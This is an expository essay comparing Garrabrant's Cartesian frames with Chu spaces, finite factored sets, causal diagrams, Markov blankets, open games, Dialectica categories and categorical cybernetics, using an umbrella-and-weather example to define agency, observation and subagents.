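The second member's table is the same with rain and sun exchanged. Their tensor has four rows, one for each pair of decisions, but only two columns, because the functions g and h can agree only if both treat the weather as rainy or both treat it as sunny. The resulting table is C2 again. The operation that failed with the button works here because the worlds record both the weather and the umbrella, so each member's table shows what the other has done.

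The remaining idea is to move the weather into the agent and then back out. Moving something into the agent is called internalising, and it gives the agent full control over that thing. If we internalise the weather in C2, the agent can pick any of the four umbrella worlds. If we then externalise the weather, the agent loses control of it but can still make its other choices depend on it, which brings us back to C2. An agent observes something exactly when this round trip changes nothing, apart from duplicates and an exception for agents with no options. Starting from C1, the round trip also ends at C2, so the agent gains the ability to observe the weather.

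The agreement between such definitions matters because a single definition might owe its consequences to an arbitrary choice of wording. "Has every conditional policy", "splits into a product" and "survives being moved in and out" are less likely to all pick out the same tables by accident. Without the imported product and tensor, Garrabrant could hardly have stated two of these ideas so briefly, and he would have had fewer ways to check the original definition.

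The agreement doesn't show that the definition matches what people mean by observing, however. Equivalent definitions share their odd consequences, including the observable meteor.

Garrabrant also saw a use for having definitions that agree in exact cases, because they may differ in approximate ones. He relates the product and the tensor to two views of what an agent should do with new information. On the first, "updateful" view, an agent that sees rain treats the sunny worlds as if they didn't exist. On the second, "updateless" view, it becomes the part of itself whose choices affect only the rainy worlds. The two views give the same result when observation is perfect, but a real agent's forecast might be wrong, so its rainy-day decision occasionally affects what happens on a sunny day. It still makes sense to speak of a part of the agent that has a very small effect on the sunny worlds,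 so Garrabrant preferred the tensor definition even though it is more complicated.

### Checking the theory by machine

Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, set out to formalise the results in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In the comments on the opening post, he explained that his setting required the objects of a category to form a set, but there are too many frames over W to form one.

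No set can contain every frame over W. Suppose one did. The definition lets any set serve as an agent's options, so each subset of these frames would give a different frame. But Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so there can't be a different frame for each subset. Ordinary mathematics avoids the contradiction by letting the objects of a category form a collection too large to be a set, which is hard to reproduce neatly in higher-order logic.

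Kumar asked whether finite frames would be enough. They are closed under the operations he needed, because there are only finitely many morphisms between two finite frames, so their tensor and lollipop are also finite. Garrabrant replied that little would be lost and that he had mostly imagined finite cases. He expected infinite frames to matter if someone later added mixed strategies, since an agent that can choose any probability between 0 and 1 has infinitely many options.

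Checking in this much detail turned up several small faults. In the proof that the product and tensor definitions of observability agree, one step worked only after deleting duplicate columns. The equivalence also needed an exception for agents without options, because in the frame with no rows and no columns, the agent observes everything under the product definition but not under one version of the tensor definition. Neither fault affects an example of interest, but both are easy to miss in a theory that treats equivalent tables as interchangeable. When Kumar commented on the tenth post that some of its isomorphisms were really equalities, Garrabrant replied that he never considers equality of frames.

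### Every small category in a table

A theorem about Chu spaces explains why so many kinds of structure can be written as tables. Any small category, meaning one whose objects and maps form sets, has a copy inside the category of Chu spaces over some W. The maps between two objects of the original category correspond exactly to the morphisms between their tables.

The construction takes W to be the set of all maps in the category. The table for an object X has a row for each map into X and a column for each map out of X, and each cell contains the composite of the two. A map f from X to Y then gives a morphism between their tables. It sends a row r of X's table to f ∘ r, and a column c of Y's table back to c ∘ f. The condition on morphisms becomes

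(c ∘ f) ∘ r = c ∘ (f ∘ r),

which is the associative law that every category obeys. Conversely, given any morphism (g, h) between the two tables, let f be the row to which g sends X's identity map. Checking the condition on the identity maps shows that g and h must be the two functions that f produces.

The chain 0 ≤ 1 is a small example. As a category, it has two objects and three maps: the two identities and one map m from 0 to 1. The table for 0 has one row and two columns, containing the identity of 0 and m. The table for 1 has two rows and one column, containing the identity of 1 and m. As in the chain, there is one morphism from the first table to the second and none in the other direction.

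The theorem shows that Chu spaces are very general. Someone who later wants a different small category of agents, with its own maps, can find a copy of it among the categories of tables, so adopting Chu spaces doesn't rule out much. The copy may be awkward to use, though. One standard way of writing groups as tables needs 41 columns for the group with two elements and 1,045 for a group with four. Operations such as products don't always carry over either. In the chain, the product of 0 and 1 is 0, but the product of their tables has two rows and three columns and isn't the table for 0.

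Being a Chu space also puts little constraint on an object. Whatever holds for all Chu spaces also holds for tables that encode groups and building schedules, so it isn't specific to agents. Even the added definitions apply to tables that have nothing to do with agency. The table for 1 in the chain has a single column, so by Garrabrant's definition its "agent" controls whether the result is m or the identity of 1, although nothing in the chain makes a choice.

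## Which formalisms without categories could have done the job?

Instead of Chu spaces, Garrabrant could have used game forms, Pearl's causal diagrams, Markov blankets or his own later factored sets. Each can describe someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, and none needs a category. They differ mainly in how much one has to supply before using them. Three earlier tables make good test cases: C1, whose agent packs without knowing the weather; C2, whose agent can look out a window first; and L, in which the weather depends on the umbrella.

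### Game forms

A game form is a game without payoffs. It consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function from combinations of strategies to outcomes. A two-player game form is therefore the same object as a Cartesian frame, and C1, C2 and L are already game forms. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that replacing each world with a pair of numbers for how much each side values it gives an ordinary game. Garrabrant adds that giving the environment preferences is a bit weird.

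The options and the outcome function are enough to work out what each side controls and observes, and to prove general facts about control and observation. For example, an agent that can observe whether it is raining and whether it is windy can also observe whether it is both. For any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option b, "a₀ if it is windy, otherwise a₁", because it can observe wind. Because it can observe rain, it also has the option "b if it is raining, otherwise a₁", which amounts to "a₀ if it is raining and windy, otherwise a₁". The same post proves that if an agent can observe a set of worlds, no column of its table contains worlds from both inside and outside the set. Both columns of L contain a rainy world and a sunny one, so the agent of L can't observe rain.

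Game theorists sometimes reduce a game form to an effectivity function, which records only the sets of outcomes that each side can ensure. This loses information about what the agent can observe. For example, adding a third column to C2 that reads ur, nr, ns, nr would leave the sets that each side can ensure unchanged, but the agent would no longer observe rain.

A game form describes one division of the world. To say that the agent of C2 is stronger than the agent of C1, or that Alice belongs to a team, we have to compare two game forms, and the definition provides no way to do this. One could add functions between strategy sets case by case, as Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild did when they defined commitments and teams with plain sets and functions. But a single rule for all such comparisons, which also allowed them to be chained together, would already have most of the structure of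 a category.

### Causal diagrams

In the tables, only the arrangement of the cells distinguishes C1 from L. A causal diagram shows this kind of difference directly. It consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The probabilities for each variable depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and the probability of a complete outcome x is the product

P(x) = ∏ᵥ P(xᵥ | values of v's parents).

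The umbrella example needs two variables, weather and umbrella. C1 has no arrow between them. C2 has an arrow from weather to umbrella, so P(weather, umbrella) = P(weather) × P(umbrella | weather). L has an arrow from umbrella to weather.

Once we fill in the probabilities, though, the diagram describes what the agent does, whereas a frame lists what it could do. If the person at the window takes an umbrella every day, the weather doesn't affect the choice, so the probabilities look the same as for someone with no window. C2 has a row for this policy and one for each of the other three. We can fix the diagram by making the policy a third variable, with its own arrow to the umbrella.

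Pearl also showed how to infer arrows from data by checking which variables are independent, and under what conditions. This doesn't work with only weather and umbrella, because if the two are correlated, an arrow in either direction fits the data. A third variable may help. Suppose that people in a hurry forget their umbrellas, and that being in a hurry has nothing to do with the weather. Among days without an umbrella, hurry and weather are correlated, because if it was raining, a hurry is a likely explanation for the missing umbrella. Assuming there are no hidden variables, the only arrows that fit this pattern run from hurry and weather into umbrella.

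*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) argues that inference from a diagram relies heavily on the assumption that the variables are already given. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason from the wrong variables. The four umbrella worlds can be grouped in 15 ways, and each grouping is a possible variable. One of them, "match", groups the worlds by whether the umbrella matches the weather. A diagram with "weather" and "umbrella" leaves "match" out, whereas a table of worlds gives all three the same status.

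We can't simply put every possible variable into one causal diagram, because many variables determine others. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the average of several numbers, and rainfall gives another example. Let X be the exact amount of rain, Y whether it rained at all, and Z whether someone took an umbrella. The person looks only at whether it is raining, and sometimes forgets the umbrella. Once we know Y, learning X doesn't help us predict Z. Once we know X, we already know Y, so learning Y doesn't help either. In a causal diagram, those two facts together would imply that the umbrella is independent of the rain. It isn't, so no arrangement of arrows among the three variables can show all of their independences.

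### Markov blankets and boundaries

A causal diagram doesn't mark where the agent ends. A Markov blanket does, by separating some variables from others. It is a set of variables B that makes the inside I and the outside O independent once we know B:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

In the umbrella example, the inside might be the person's thoughts and the outside the weather. The blanket is what the person sees through the window and whether they pick up the umbrella. If we know both, also knowing the weather doesn't help us infer what they were thinking.

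This method takes variables and a probability distribution as given and derives candidates for the boundary. A frame has no probabilities, so the method needs more input than a frame does, and that input affects the answer. If the person always carries an umbrella, the decision never varies and is independent of everything, so even an empty set of variables separates it from the weather. Which variables form a boundary therefore depends on what the person usually does. C2 has the same rows whichever one the person picks, and the blanket has no counterpart to the rows they don't pick.

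Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, built on Markov blankets in a series of posts about the boundaries of living systems, such as cell membranes, skin and national borders. The first post, *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022), is subtitled "a key missing concept from utility theory". *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a boundary as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". The boundary approximately separates the system's interior, which Critch calls its viscera, from the rest of the world. Its passive features carry influence inward and its active features carry it outward, as eyes and hands do for the person with the umbrella. The boundary and viscera must also make decisions together that keep the system going, so a stone doesn't qualify.

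Critch lists Cartesian frames as related work, alongside Karl Friston's active inference, which also uses Markov blankets to describe living things, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's functional decision theory. Critch says readers need none of the three to follow the definition. Cartesian frames and Critch's definition match up fairly easily. A frame has only two sides, so its agent covers both the boundary and the viscera, and it has no built-in time steps, whereas Critch's definition is meant for systems that persist through time. The two differ more in purpose. The theory of Cartesian frames still applies if one puts the weather on the agent's side, but Critch wants a condition that most ways of dividing up the world would fail.

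Garrabrant's reply, *Boundaries vs Frames*, begins with a world made of atomic objects, such as physical atoms or the cells of a simulated grid, each with its own set of possible states. A boundary sorts the objects into those inside and those outside. Every world is then a combination of an inside state and an outside state, so every boundary gives us a frame. But some frames don't come from any boundary. If the only objects are the umbrella and the weather, a boundary with something on each side must separate the two. We can also describe the four worlds by the weather and whether the umbrella matches it, and no boundary produces that description.

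### Finite factored sets

Finite factored sets, Garrabrant's 2021 framework, allow all of these descriptions. The definition starts with partitions, which sort the elements of a set into non-empty groups so that each element is in exactly one group. We can think of a partition as a question with one group for each answer. For instance, "Is it raining?" sorts the four umbrella worlds into two pairs.

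A factorization of a finite set S is a collection B of such questions, each with more than one possible answer, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one element of S. The pair (S, B) is a finite factored set, and the questions in B are its factors. The four umbrella worlds have four factorizations. Three have two questions each: weather and umbrella, weather and match, or umbrella and match. The fourth has a single question, "Which world is it?"

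Weather and umbrella are suitable factors for C1. C2 needs more, because its agent has four policies. We can use three questions with two answers each: what the weather is, what the agent would do if it rained, and what it would do if it were sunny. This gives a set of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements.

| Weather | Act if rain | Act if sun | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | u | u | ur |
| r | u | n | ur |
| r | n | u | nr |
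| r | n | n | nr |
| s | u | u | us |
| s | n | u | us |
| s | u | n | ns |
| s | n | n | ns |

The eight elements are the eight cells of C2's table, and the four worlds partition them into pairs. The two cells in each pair differ only in a plan that the agent never had to carry out.

Garrabrant defines a model of the worlds we can tell apart as a factored set together with a function from its elements to those worlds. The worlds themselves may not factor in any useful way. If we add the meteor from earlier, there are five worlds, and because five is prime, they have only the single-question factorization. But we can add "meteor" as a third answer to the weather question. The model then has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 elements, four of which map to the meteor world.

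The rest of the theory follows from the definition of a question's history, which is the smallest set of factors that always suffices to answer it. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, and one question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. For L we use two factors, the umbrella and the environment's choice between columns x and y.

| Frame | History of weather | History of umbrella | Which comes first |
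|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | weather | umbrella | neither |
| C2 | weather | weather, act if rain, act if sun | weather |
| L | umbrella, column | umbrella | umbrella |

Garrabrant thinks factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames mostly failed to, but "before" has a special sense here. Suppose the agent of C2 gets wet only if it rains and it has no umbrella. Its plan for sunny weather can't affect this, so the history of "Does it get wet?" contains only the weather and the plan for rain. The history of the umbrella contains both of those and the plan for sunny weather. Because the first history is part of the second, getting wet comes before carrying the umbrella.

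### Time from data

Garrabrant's main theorem connects these histories with statistics by showing that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. So if two things look independent in a large dataset, a natural guess is that they are orthogonal in whatever produced the data.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and someone's umbrella matches the weather on 90% of days, whether rainy or sunny. Weather and umbrella are correlated, but that alone doesn't determine the direction of the arrow between them. Weather and match are independent, so we take them to be orthogonal, meaning that their histories share no factors. The umbrella and the match together determine the weather, so every factor in the weather's history must be in the history of the umbrella or the match. None is in the match's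 history, so all are in the umbrella's. By the same reasoning, the umbrella's history also contains the match's whole history, which has at least one factor because the match varies. The umbrella's history therefore strictly contains the weather's, so the weather comes first.

Pearl's methods would give the same conclusion if someone supplied "match" as a third variable. Factored sets include every question one can ask about the worlds, so nobody has to think of "match" beforehand. But the inference requires the match rate to be the same in both kinds of weather. If the person is more careful on rainy days, weather and match are no longer independent, and the argument doesn't apply.

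Equal probabilities cause a worse problem. If it rains on half of all days, and someone without a window decides whether to take an umbrella by tossing a fair coin, then any two of weather, umbrella and match are independent. By the argument above, the weather comes before the umbrella, but swapping the two names gives the opposite order. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely possibilities. It treats such independence as a numerical coincidence that would disappear if the coin were slightly biased. But a reasoner with no information may well assign equal probabilities on purpose. In the AXRP interview of June 2021, Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but this was only an idea.

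### Why Garrabrant moved on from frames

Garrabrant had doubts about Cartesian frames because they assume the product A × E and the function from it to W, which he thought a theory should derive. He wanted to state the independence of agent and environment as a condition that might or might not hold, which led him to orthogonality.

Two questions can fail to be orthogonal even when every combination of answers can occur. All four combinations of weather and umbrella occur in C2, but changing the weather while keeping the agent's plans fixed may also change the umbrella, so these two questions aren't orthogonal. The agent's whole policy and the weather are orthogonal, which is why we can draw C2 as a table with policies as rows and weather as columns. The function to W also becomes a claim we can check, that the policy and the weather together determine the world. Garrabrant notes that a model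 of W with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that the model doesn't record which factor is the agent.

A game form has the same product and function but no morphisms, so the doubts apply to it too and give no reason to avoid category theory. Garrabrant had another reason, besides those already mentioned, for presenting the new framework with plain sets: he had been struck by the numbers of factorizations. A set of four elements has 4, a set of six has 61 and a set of eight has 1,681. This sequence was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists some 300,000 others. He said he found it hard to know what other people had already done, and looking up the sequence seemed an objective test, so he kept the combinatorial presentation.

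Garrabrant also had a longer-standing motive: to remove loops from the description of decisions. For example, someone takes an umbrella because they expect to get wet without one. The outcome seems to affect the decision through the expectation, and the decision then affects the outcome. Garrabrant proposes that the expectation is a rougher version of the outcome. In a factored set, a rougher question never comes later than a finer one, since anything that suffices to answer the finer question also answers the rougher one. The rough version can therefore come before the decision and the detailed outcome after it. Causal diagrams fail here because the rough and detailed versions would be separate variables that determine each other.

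### Observation and subagents without maps

An agent in a factored set is also a question: "Which option does it take?" In Garrabrant's definition, the agent observes the weather if its question is orthogonal to the weather and splits into parts, one for each kind of weather, each of which makes no difference to the world in any other weather. In C2 the parts are the plan for rain, which doesn't matter when it is sunny, and the plan for sun, which doesn't matter when it rains. In C1 the agent makes only one choice, which matters in both kinds of weather, so no such split exists. The parts are the two team members from the tensor definition of observability, but Garrabrant's definition here needs no tensor. The meteor still counts as observable, because none of the agent's plans matter if it strikes.

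To express "makes no difference when it is sunny", we need a notion of history that applies to only some of the elements. The history of a question within an event C is the smallest set of factors that determines the answer within C, and for which any answers that occur in C are compatible with any answers to the remaining factors that occur in C. If we learn about C1 only that the umbrella matches the weather, then rain goes with an umbrella and sun with none. We can no longer treat the two factors separately, so the history of each question contains both. Two questions X and Y are orthogonal given a third question Z if, within each possible answer to Z, their histories have no factor in common.

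Garrabrant says that Z "screens off" X from Y when X and Y are orthogonal given Z. In his new definition, C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from the world. Screening off replaces factoring through D, and the world replaces ⊥. For example, suppose Alice and Bob take an umbrella only if both say they want one, and the world records only the weather and the umbrella. Alice's remark can affect the world only through their joint decision, so once we know the decision, we learn nothing more about the world from her remark. Her remark is therefore a subagent of the decision.

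The new condition has a symmetry that the old one lacked. If the decision screens off Alice's remark from the world, it also screens off the world from Alice's remark. Formally, the world is then also a subagent of the decision, with Alice's remark in the role of the world. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents could break the symmetry. Garrabrant replied that it could, but that he had no good reason to do this, since he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He acknowledged that the translation might have lost something.

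The 2021 paper also explains how to carry over multiplicative subagents, which are the members of a team. The model has three factors, one each for the member, the rest of the team and the environment. Commitments are less natural in this setting. Someone who promises always to carry an umbrella gives up some answers to a question rather than answering a smaller part of it, so we would have to represent the promise by restricting S to a subset.

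Factored sets also handle some counterfactuals differently from causal diagrams. In Pearl's framework, we can always ask what would have happened with an umbrella, by cutting the arrows into that variable and setting its value. Garrabrant changes factors instead. In C1 the umbrella is a factor, so the question has one answer. In C2 it isn't, so we could give the agent an umbrella by changing its plan for rain, its plan for sun, or sometimes the weather, and these changes can lead to different worlds. He thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't.

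Still, Garrabrant told Filan that he was more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets. He used to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's predictions. That definition is harder to state in a theory that puts events in a consistent time order. He hoped that agents might be systems for which different notions of time conflict. For the person with the umbrella, the prospect of rain leads to the packing, though the packing physically happens before the rain.

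### Factored sets since 2021

The later work has mostly been about causality and probability. *Factored space models* gives a recipe for turning any causal diagram into a factored set, with one factor for each pairing of a variable with a combination of its parents' values. For an arrow from weather to umbrella, the recipe gives one factor for the weather, one for the umbrella if it rains and one for the umbrella if it is sunny, the same three factors we used for C2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the factored set preserves the independences the diagram implies, and that one variable is an ancestor of another in the diagram exactly when it comes strictly before it in the factored set. There is no general recipe in the other direction, because factored sets can represent cases, like the rainfall example, that no diagram fits.

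Factored spaces differ from causal abstraction, which gives each level of description its own causal model and relates the levels by transformations between models. In a factored space, "how much rain" and "whether it rained" are two functions on the same set, so relating them doesn't require a map between models. Cartesian frames are closer to causal abstraction because a functor takes the detailed frames to the rough ones. Working inside a single, larger model therefore avoids some of the maps between models, provided that someone can write that model down.

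The original theory covers only finite sets, and its main theorem fails for some infinite ones. For example, consider two questions about an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses: whether they are all heads, and whether they are all tails. However biased the coins, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two questions are always independent. But both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theory to general probability spaces by fixing a reference distribution and ignoring events with probability zero under it. A question whose answer is certain under that distribution then has an empty history, and the theorem holds again.

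*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) develops another theory of causality on probability spaces. It defines causal effects the way probability theory defines independence, first for single events and then for collections of events. Frames also begin with events, since control and observation are properties of sets of worlds.

Garrabrant has since written, in a note at the top of *Boundaries vs Frames*, that the factored sets framework is wrong because it can't represent "the direction of entanglement". Two questions are entangled when they aren't orthogonal, and that relation is symmetric. The theory can order them only if one question's history contains the other's. If each history has a factor that the other lacks, we know that the questions are connected but not which way the influence runs.

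### Agency relative to a frame

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents through rewards, have reached a similar view of the boundary without any of these formalisms. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency "must be made relative to a reference frame". They start from an existing account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that establishing each of these four properties first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

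To illustrate the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary. The source of an action also depends on which causal variables we use. For this they cite Kenton and colleagues, who noted that their 2023 method for finding agents in a causal model gives an answer that depends on the choice of variables.

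Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C behaves as if its goal were 20 °C, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Adaptation raises the same problem. The agent in C2 who carries an umbrella exactly when it rains changes their behaviour with the weather, but they also follow one fixed rule, which is a single row in C2.

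The four arguments show that our verdict depends on choices we make. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary, which is harder to establish. If one boundary lets us predict a system much better than another, we have a reason to prefer it. They discuss this possibility, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. They leave the question of how to choose a frame for later work.

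Abel and colleagues' frames cover more than Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which fix the boundary, assume that the agent can choose, and leave out goals. But a Cartesian frame is a definite mathematical object, while Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal definition for later, suggesting that the boundary might be a cut through a graph or a Markov blanket. Without that definition, we can say that two observers may disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because they use different frames, but we can't calculate which of one observer's conclusions would still hold in the other's frame. With Cartesian frames we sometimes can, because a morphism carries over whatever an agent can ensure.

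## Which other categorical settings were available?

Anyone who describes agents with category theory still has to choose a category. When Garrabrant began posting in October 2020, logicians already had Dialectica categories, which use the same tables as Chu spaces but different maps, and some game theorists were using open games. Other settings followed within a few years. Hirsh lists David Spivak, Toby St. Clere Smithe, Stuart Armstrong and Valeria de Paiva among the speakers at the May 2021 summit, and each worked in a different setting. Garrabrant's talk there was about finite factored sets.

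The settings differ most in what their maps represent. In Garrabrant's category, an object is a situation containing an agent and an environment, and a map compares two situations. In open games, an object is only a boundary that signals cross, and a map from one boundary to another is an agent. Composing two maps therefore connects two agents, so that one responds to what the other has done.

### Lenses

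Jules Hedges, Neil Ghani and others developed open games to assemble large games from small ones. The basic part of an open game is the lens, which programmers use to update pieces of a data structure. A lens carries information forward and then something back.

Suppose someone hears a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, finds out what the weather is, and tells the forecaster whether the forecast was right. Let X be the set of forecasts, Y the choices, R the kinds of weather and S the verdicts. The lens is a pair of functions:

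v: X → Y and u: X × R → S.

The function v turns a forecast into a choice, and u turns the forecast and the actual weather into a verdict. The verdict depends on the forecast as well as the weather because rain makes a forecast of rain right and a forecast of sun wrong.

*The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) gives the rule for chaining lenses. If a second lens has functions v′: Y → Z and u′: Y × Q → R, the chain sends x forward to v′(v(x)) and sends a consequence q back to u(x, u′(v(x), q)). The second process receives q and passes its own output, u′(v(x), q), back to the first process.

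A Chu morphism also has a forward and a backward function, g: A → B and h: F → E. But h takes only the environment option f as input, while u also takes the forward input. A Chu morphism must satisfy a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, whereas any v and u of the right types make a lens.

### Dialectica categories

In *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* (2007), Valeria de Paiva compares two kinds of map that lie between these extremes. Dialectica categories are named after the journal where Kurt Gödel published the interpretation of arithmetic that inspired them. Their objects can be the same tables as Chu spaces, with "true" or "false" in each cell. For agents, we can read "true" as a good outcome, such as staying dry.

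| Maps | Backward function | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chu spaces | h(f) | a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f |
| Dialectica, main version | h(f) | if a · h(f) is good, so is g(a) ⋆ f |
| Dialectica, Gödel's version | h(a, f) | if a · h(a, f) is good, so is g(a) ⋆ f |
| Lenses | h(a, f) | none |

The main version replaces the equation with a one-way implication, so the second agent only has to do at least as well as the first. For example, suppose rain is certain, and one person is committed to going without an umbrella while another is committed to carrying one. Each person's table has a single cell, "wet" for the first and "dry" for the second. No Chu morphism connects the two tables, but there is a Dialectica map from wet to dry.

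In Gödel's version, the backward function also takes a as an input, so the environment can in effect respond to the agent's move. In matching pennies, with a match as the good outcome, the main version has no map from the game to a frame whose only cell is "differ", because h must choose one column in advance and some row has a match in that column. Gödel's version does have such a map, because h can choose the column that doesn't match the agent's coin. In general, a map in Gödel's version exists between non-empty tables exactly when the second agent can guarantee a good outcome or the first can't. These maps therefore only compare what the two agents can guarantee.

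The last row of the table follows if there is only one truth value. Every cell is then the same, so the condition always holds, leaving a lens. Hedges credits a comment by Dusko Pavlović for this connection.

The table also shows where the symmetry of agent and environment breaks. In the main Dialectica version, de Paiva shows that transposing a table and exchanging "true" and "false" reverses the maps. Transposing alone isn't enough. The exchange works because if "C good" implies "D good", then "D bad" implies "C bad". But it turns the environment into an opponent that wants whatever the agent doesn't, which suits a zero-sum game better than an indifferent environment such as the weather. Even this reversal fails in Gödel's version and in lenses, where the forward and backward functions can't exchange places because the backward one needs an input that the forward one doesn't have.

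Dialectica maps also require an ordering of the outcomes, which Chu morphisms do not use. Garrabrant left preferences out on purpose. If he had wanted them, switching to the main Dialectica version would have been a small change, since de Paiva shows that its sums and products are the same as those for Chu spaces.

### The umbrella agent as an open game

An open game has a set of strategy profiles, a lens for each profile, and a rule that determines which profiles are optimal in each context. A context is everything outside the game that its players need for their decision. It consists of a history h, which fixes what they observe, and a continuation k, which fixes the payoff of each result.

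The person at the window is what Hedges calls a decision, an open game with one player. The player observes an element of X = {r, s} and chooses from Y = {u, n}, so a strategy is a function σ from X to Y. The strategy is optimal in the context (h, k) if k(σ(h)) ≥ k(y) for every choice y. Suppose the person gets a payoff of 2 for staying dry with free hands, 1 for staying dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet.

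| Strategy | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur, 1 (best) | us, 1 |
| never carry | nr, 0 | ns, 2 (best) |
| match the rain | ur, 1 (best) | ns, 2 (best) |
| match the sun | nr, 0 | us, 1 |

Without the numbers, this is C2, the frame with a window. The open game adds a reason to choose one row. Because k could assign any payoffs, including ones that favor getting wet, the open game also has many more contexts than C2 has columns, and no strategy is best in every context.

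The open game also requires us to specify more at the start. C2 is a table of worlds, and we examined its rows to find out that its agent can observe rain. In the open game, we specified that the agent observes the weather when we chose X. We also specified that carrying an umbrella is an action and that "match the rain" is a policy built from actions, a distinction that C2 doesn't make. Garrabrant wanted to derive these facts, so open games would have required him to assume much of what he hoped to explain.

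In return, open games handle many agents well. In the ultimatum game, for example, the proposer's lens passes its offer to the responder's. If the responder accepts only fair offers, the composition rule makes that strategy part of the proposer's continuation, in which only a fair offer pays. The responder's history is the offer the proposer actually makes. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each is optimal in the context that the other creates. Each player belongs to the other's context until we treat them as one system, so the boundary between agent and environment moves as we assemble the game.

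Specifying the connections also avoids the spurious environments of the tensor. If Alice and Bob can each press a button, we can represent the button as an open game with no players that receives both choices and outputs "pressed" or "unpressed". Nothing else is connected to the button, so Alice and Bob can keep it unpressed as a team. Separate Cartesian frames for Alice and Bob don't include these connections.

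In an open game, a choice that travels forward can come back as a consequence, but a consequence can't turn round and become something the agent observed before choosing. *Coherence for Lenses and Open Games* (Hedges, 2017) therefore finds only a partial duality. In his 2019 paper, Hedges replaces lenses with a setting that allows both turns, and illustrates it with a version of matching pennies in which each player can respond to the other's move. This game can deadlock, with each player waiting for the other to go first. Every cell of a Cartesian frame has to contain a possible world, so we could write this game as a frame only if we counted deadlock as a possible world.

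### Agents that learn and repeat

Smithe (2021) points out in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* that open games have no dynamics of their own. They describe a situation of choice but not how anyone comes to choose well, so he adds a dynamical system that plays the game. He also shows that Bayesian inference has the same two-way form. The forward pass turns a belief about hidden causes into a prediction of the data. The backward pass needs both the original belief and the actual data to produce an updated belief, just as u needs both of its inputs.

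Categorical cybernetics, the study of controlled processes that grew out of this work, gives a lens a third connection for whoever is steering it. With P for the controller's settings and P′ for the feedback it receives, the functions become

P × X → Y and P × X × R → P′ × S.

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) describes agents as acting on a system through this extra connection. This gives three parts instead of two: the agent, the process it steers, and the outside world. In driving, these would be the driver, the car and the road, while a Cartesian frame for the driver would count the car as part of the environment.

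The same form fits machine learning, where the settings are a network's weights and the feedback determines how to adjust them. Capucci (2022), in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, develops the analogy by matching payoff functions to the error signal that trains a network. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) adds repeated forward and backward passes against an outside environment.

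Much of this work uses optics, a generalisation of lenses. An optic's forward part stores in a memory M whatever its backward part will need, so the two parts are functions X → M ⊗ Y and M ⊗ R → S, where ⊗ places two things side by side. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes that lenses privilege the forward direction, while optics treat forward and backward maps equally but require heavier machinery. The memory still passes from the forward part to the backward part, though, so the two can't simply swap roles as agent and environment do when a table is transposed.

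### Interfaces that change

A person with closed eyes receives less from the world than one with open eyes, and a car's GPS receives nothing in a tunnel. David Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, uses these examples to motivate interfaces whose possible inputs depend on their current output. He represents such an interface with a polynomial functor, a standard construction that Spivak, Nelson Niu and others have applied to interacting systems. If O is the set of outputs and Iₒ is the set of inputs available while the output is o, the interface is

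p(y) = Σₒ yᴵₒ,

with one term for each output o in O, and the inputs as the exponent.

Suppose our person can open the curtain and see rain or sun, or leave it closed and see nothing informative. There are two possible inputs when the curtain is open and only one when it is closed, so the interface is y² + y.

The same polynomial also gives the number of rows in a Cartesian frame. After looking or not looking, the person either takes an umbrella or doesn't. Putting 2 in place of y for these two choices gives 2² + 2 = 6 rows, four for the policies of someone who looks and two for those of someone who doesn't. If the worlds record whether the person looked, this agent can't observe rain in Garrabrant's sense. That would require an option like "leave the curtain closed if it rains, otherwise open it", and the person can't know about the rain before deciding about the curtain. If the worlds don't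 record it, the two rows for not looking duplicate two of the others, and deleting the duplicates gives C2, whose agent does observe rain. The polynomial already separates the two stages, but the frame needs Garrabrant's externalising operation to do so.

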